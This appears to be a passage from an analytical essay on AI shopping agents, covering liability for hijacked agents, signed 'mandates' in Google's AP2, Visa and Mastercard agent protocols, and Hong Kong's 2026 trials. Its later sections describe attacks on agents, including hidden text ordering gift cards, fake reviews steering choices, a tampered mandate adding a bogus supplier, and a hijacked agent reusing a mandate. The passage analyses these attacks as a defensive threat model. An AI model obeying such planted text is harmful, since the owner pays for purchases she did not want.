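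The CFPB could act without waiting for a case. It could add a sentence about software to its comment on people who exceed their authority, which mentions family members and co-workers. It could also say whether a clause like Citi's on leaked credentials is a forbidden waiver. In January, the Consumer Bankers Association thought immediate changes to the law were unlikely and perhaps unnecessary, and preferred that the industry write private rules covering developers, merchants and banks. Such rules could require developers to keep logs and share them in a dispute, which Regulation E does not do, but they could not reduce the protection the Act gives consumers.

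Whoever decides who bears the loss when an agent is hijacked will also influence whether banks let agents in. Banks that must refund every hijacking but cannot inspect the agents have a reason to keep blocking them. If customers must bear the loss, banks can open their systems with less financial risk, but a customer who has read the terms may not want to share her password. A criminal court would have to decide separately whether a warning in a log that only the agent has read counts as something its owner knew, and banking rules will not settle that.

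## What signed agent credentials can and cannot prove

Many disputes over an agent's purchases are about what its owner allowed, and at present the main evidence is the agent's own log. A signed record of the owner's permission would help, especially if the supplier could check it before shipping. PYMNTS's *Why It’s Time to Know Your Agent* (2026) describes how suppliers currently cannot tell whether an ordering agent is legitimate, has exceeded its limits or is impersonating a real buyer. Payment companies and regulators are therefore working on "know your agent" checks, which are meant to establish which agent is acting, for whom, and with what authority.

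Most of these checks rely on digital signatures like the ones that authorize payments from a crypto wallet. The signer signs a message with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the secret key signed exactly that message.

### Signing for a pump in advance

Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group best known for standards that replace passwords. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* treats the shopping agent as "a potential attacker" because a language model writes its messages. The other parties must check those messages with ordinary code, which applies the same rules whatever the messages say.

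Suppose the nursery owner wants her agent to be able to replace a pump while she sleeps. The agent first drafts two documents, called mandates. The checkout mandate lists the products the agent may buy and the suppliers it may use. The payment mandate names the card and limits the amount. Both are "open", meaning no particular order exists yet.

The agent sends the two draft mandates to a "trusted surface", a screen that runs on ordinary code, perhaps in the owner's banking app. The owner reads the limits there and approves them with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs both mandates with her key. The mandates also contain the agent's public key, so a thief who copied them could not use them without the agent's secret key.

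When the pump fails, the agent fills a cart at an approved supplier. The supplier signs the cart, including the price, to show that it will fill the order. The agent then writes "closed" mandates for this one order and signs them with its own key. Each contains a hash of the signed cart, a short string that would change if anyone altered the cart. This prevents the agent from getting approval to pay for a pump and then spending the money on a television.

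The agent sends the payment mandates to the credential provider, which supplies the card details and may be the owner's bank. The credential provider checks the signatures and the limits, then issues a token for this payment. The agent takes the token and the checkout mandates to the supplier, which confirms that it signed this cart and that the cart meets the owner's conditions. The supplier's payment processor confirms that the token belongs to that cart. The supplier and the processor then sign receipts.

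AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives an exact test for the contents of the cart. A mandate can have several entries, each with a quantity and a list of acceptable products. Let *qᵢ* be the quantity in entry *i*, *cⱼ* the number of units of product *j* in the cart, and *xᵢⱼ* the number of those units that count toward entry *i*. The cart passes if someone can choose whole numbers *xᵢⱼ*, using only acceptable products for each entry, so that

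*Σⱼ xᵢⱼ = qᵢ for every entry i, and Σᵢ xᵢⱼ = cⱼ for every product j*

The cart must therefore contain everything the owner approved and nothing else. If she approved one pump, in either of two models, a cart with both fails, and so does a cart with ten pumps, however high her spending limit.

These rules suit planned purchases better than emergencies. AP2 recommends that an open mandate expire as soon as the task allows. In the documentation's example, a mandate to buy a $199 pair of sneakers lasts an hour, and the agent closes it after 19 seconds. A pump may fail at any time during the summer, so the owner would have to leave a mandate open for months or let the agent wake her. The agent would also have to wake her if both approved models were out of stock.

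After the sale, the supplier and the agent can each produce the checkout mandate, and the companies that handled the money can produce the payment mandate. An investigator can match the two by their shared hash and detect any alteration. This would give the bank better evidence of what the owner allowed than a log that she or her software company controls. However, the bank would hold only a hash of the cart, and AP2 does not yet include an automatic way to request the cart. It also does not specify how long anyone must keep these records or how a dispute should proceed.

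### Whose key it is

Under AP2, the nursery owner can sign a mandate herself, or the company that provides her agent can sign for her if the companies checking the mandate trust that provider. In the sneaker example, the open mandate is signed with the provider's key. A provider's signature proves only that the provider vouched for the user's approval. It is as reliable as the provider's login system, and a thief who stole the provider's key could forge the approval of any of its users.

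Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol uses signatures mainly to identify the agent. According to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*, Visa vets each agent and issues it a key. The agent uses the key to sign its requests to a shop's website. Visa says the signed information shows that a trusted agent is trying to look up or buy a specific product, and also helps the shop recognize the customer. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* presents the protocol as a way for shops to tell legitimate agents from malicious bots. Mastercard's Agent Pay also registers agents, and gives them substitute card numbers, called agentic tokens, that work only within the customer's permissions.

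Visa's signature could show the pump supplier that an approved agent was making the request, and an AP2 mandate could show that the order fell within limits somebody had signed. The supplier would have to rely on an earlier identity check by a bank or software company to learn who signed them.

A shop may eventually face several of these systems at once. In September 2026, Ant International, Mastercard and Visa began work on a framework for recognizing one another's trusted agents, through an industry platform convened by Singapore's central bank (Gordon 2026, *‘Know your agent’*). In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology started an initiative on agent standards in February, according to PYMNTS.

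### The trials of 2026

Hong Kong has one of the broadest official testing programs. In August, four financial regulators chose 36 projects for it from nearly 100 proposals, according to *First cohort of GenA.I. Sandbox++* from the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), which regulates the city's banks. Thirty financial institutions and 27 technology partners are taking part. The partners listed by the pension regulator MPFA (2026) include Google and Visa Hong Kong. Only some of the projects concern payments, and others cover insurance claims or customer service.

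The payments arm of the Hong Kong telecom company HKT (2026) will try to tie each agent to a person or firm with a verified identity. Its "Agentic ID" uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let customers prove a fact about themselves without revealing the data behind it. Octopus (2026), which runs the city's stored-value cards, will test agents that prepare and complete selected payments, but only on instructions the customer has approved.

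The regulators said technical trials would start later in the year, and they have not announced results. HKT hopes to reduce impersonation and unauthorized actions, but it has not described a test with customers who willingly lend their identities. That would be a harder test, because the agent's credential would correctly identify a verified customer who did not control the agent.

In November the HKMA also launched Project SAGE, a study of how agents might handle shopping, company procurement and payments between machines. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong Launches Project SAGE to Study AI Agents in Finance* (2026) notes that these are areas for study rather than live services. A discussion paper published the same day asks banks whether Hong Kong should have a central register of trusted agents and a know-your-agent standard, according to 金融界's *香港金管局公布四项金融科技措施 涵盖AI代理及跨境支付等* (2026). The discussion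 paper does not require anyone to register.

Two private pilots have gone further. *Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud* (Daly, 2026) describes one of them as live. In that pilot, agents pay invoices that a business buyer has already approved. Billtrust, which helps suppliers collect money, uses Visa's protocol to recognize the agent, and BILL, which handles companies' finances, completes the payment.

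In the other, J.P. Morgan's blockchain unit, Kinexys, worked with the South Korean card company Hyundai Card. Hyundai Card's agent managed the euro balance in a Frankfurt account and could request currency trades when the account needed them. Kinexys verified the agent and compared each request with a mandate that Hyundai Card had signed. Kinexys's own agent could then make the trade, refuse it or refer it to a human. The companies have completed the first phase, in which one agent dealt with another, and plan to test one agent dealing with many.

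Daly gives no error rates or payment volumes for either pilot. Both show that companies can connect signed credentials to real payment systems, but a business had settled the difficult questions before the agent acted. In the invoice pilot, the business had approved the bill, and in the currency pilot, it had an account with the bank and a written mandate. Daly considers these pilots far from letting agents choose vendors, negotiate terms and complete purchases on their own. Daly's account doesn't suggest that anyone tried to deceive the agents or enroll one under a borrowed name.

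### From an agent's ID to a responsible person

The idea of identifying individual agents predates these products. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt, Wills and colleagues (2024) proposed giving an ID to each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. Someone dealing with that instance could look up its safety certifications, and someone harmed by it could find out whom to investigate or ask to shut it down. They compared this with aircraft, where people need to know about a particular Boeing 747 as well as the model. They thought IDs were most worthwhile for systems that could have a large effect on the world, for instance by making financial transactions.

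If each copy of the agent had its own ID, the ID could show which of the copies sharing the nursery's card had ordered the insecticide. AP2 only partly supports this, because its current version does not cover an agent that passes its authority to another agent.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that current protocols can show that an agent exists and has technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether that person validly gave it authority. The paper proposes an independent register that would list each AI system as a legal object attached to one or more identified legal persons, so that the agent's ID leads to someone a court can hold responsible. The agent would also carry "smart legal instruments", machine-readable rules that software checks each time the agent acts. These rules could refer to legislation and court decisions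 as they stand at that moment.

In the nursery's case, the register would name the owner, and a rule might forbid the agent from buying restricted insecticides without a certificate. If the state added a chemical to the restricted list, the agent could no longer buy it, even if the owner hadn't heard about the change. She or someone else with authority could also revoke the agent's permission altogether. The agent would still be property, whereas an A-corp would be a legal person with its own money.

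Some rules, such as a list of chemicals, would be easy to write this way, but a duty to take reasonable care would not. Blycha and colleagues list a formal threat model and empirical testing among the remaining work. The threat model matters a great deal because a nominee could register an agent as easily as he can open a bank account, and the register would then lead to the nominee rather than the person behind him.

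### Orders that pass every check

The table applies AP2's rules to problems like those in the earlier purchases. In this example, the owner approved buying one pump of either of two models, from any of three suppliers, for up to $1,000.

| What goes wrong | What happens to the order |
|---|---|
| The agent tries to buy ten pumps | Fails, because the quantity is wrong |
| Hidden text tells the agent to buy $900 of gift cards | Fails, because gift cards are not on the list |
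| A fake review steers the agent to the worse of the two pumps | Passes |
| An approved supplier sells a stolen pump | Passes |
| The owner signed without reading the limits | Passes |
| The account holder is lending his name to someone else | Passes |
| The agent enters a card number at an ordinary guest checkout | Nobody asks for a mandate |

Stopping the gift card purchases would be valuable because existing law does not clearly assign the loss to anyone. This works only if the agent has no other way to pay. AP2 is designed to keep card details away from the shopping agent, but an owner who also saves her card number in the agent's memory undoes that protection.

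An attacker could also interfere before the owner signs. The agent drafts the mandate, so an attacker who influenced the agent could have it add a fourth supplier that has a plausible name but no pumps to sell. AP2 requires the agent to repeat its understanding of the task to the user, and the trusted surface would show her the supplier's name. But she would have to notice the fraud, and people who approve many such screens stop reading them carefully. A signed mandate proves that the user approved it, which is good evidence of her intent only if she understood what she was approving. AP2's documentation goes further and describes signed mandates as proof of intent.

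AP2 also relies on the agent's good behavior to prevent it from reusing a mandate. The agent may not use the same open mandate for a second order unless the first has failed, but each supplier sees only its own order, so a hijacked agent could present the mandate to two suppliers at once. The credential provider sees both payments and could refuse the second if it keeps track of the mandate's use.

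A false identity is harder to deal with. A signature links an order to a key, and an earlier identity check links the key to a name. If a bank accepted an invented customer, or a seller of companies never asked who its customer was, every later signature can be valid and still lead to the wrong person. In the earlier deterrence example, perfect records raised the expected penalty for using someone else's account only from $2,850 to $3,000.

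Signatures could improve on that figure in two ways. A stolen card number would no longer be enough to place an order at a shop that required the owner's signature. Lending an account would become more awkward, because the lender would have to approve each mandate with his fingerprint and would see what he was paying for. He could still sign one broad mandate for a year, or give someone his phone, but he would find it harder to claim to the police that he didn't know about the purchases. Neither improvement would happen if the agent's provider signs on the user's behalf without checking who is at the keyboard.

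Signed credentials could also prove things other than identity. A state agency could sign a pesticide applicator's certificate, and the agent could present it when ordering insecticide. The seller's software would reject an order without the certificate, before the insecticide could harm any beekeeper's hives.

### Refusing unregistered agents

None of these checks affects an agent that shops as if it were human. Supporters reply that merchants can turn unregistered agents away, and Blycha and colleagues argue that organizations should admit only registered ones. Honest owners would have a reason to register, because fraud filters already make it hard for software to buy things. Lev Brodsky of the payments company FinteqHub told Daly that a purchase at 3 a.m. from a cloud server looks suspicious, although it is routine for an agent. The order for the nursery's pump might well have looked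 like that, and a signature that got it past the filter would be useful. If the large shops blocked all unsigned software, an unregistered agent would also have fewer places to buy.

As with the A-corp certificate, however, a shop can refuse an agent only if it recognizes it as one. Many of the agents it would miss, such as those that work through their owners' browsers, belong to people who aren't trying to hide anything. Blycha and colleagues believe that most organizations already use agents that nobody in charge approved, and an employee who lets one order parts on the company card has no registration to show. They acknowledge that participants outside the framework are one of its limits.

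A shop could close the gap by asking every buyer for a credential, including humans. That would end guest checkout, and people without a bank account or a suitable phone might be unable to buy a pump online. It would also attach a verified identity to purchases that now require only an address and a working card.

Good design can reduce the loss of privacy. Under AP2, the agent reveals only the limits that matter for the order, so the pump supplier need not learn which other suppliers the owner approved. The protocol also requires a type of signature that includes a random element. Without it, a company that held only the hash of a cart could hash likely carts until one matched, and so learn what the customer had bought. But a register that links each agent to a responsible person is useful only if somebody can look that person up, so the privacy of everyone on it would depend on who has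 access and how secure it is against theft.

Signed credentials could also limit who gets to run an agent. Visa decides which agents it approves, and each company that checks AP2 mandates can decide which agent providers to trust. A large software company will have no trouble getting approved, but a hobbyist who builds her own agent from a freely available model may have to persuade several companies that have little reason to spend time on her, some of which sell competing agents. A public register with published criteria would probably treat her more fairly, though it would put more information in one place.

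Requiring credentials only for dangerous goods would avoid much of this drawback. A seller of restricted insecticide already has to ask every customer for a certificate, human or not, so requiring a signed version would reduce privacy very little. The seller also wouldn't need to work out whether the buyer was software. A supplier that has already been paid for an ordinary $900 pump seems to have little reason to turn away a customer for lacking a credential.
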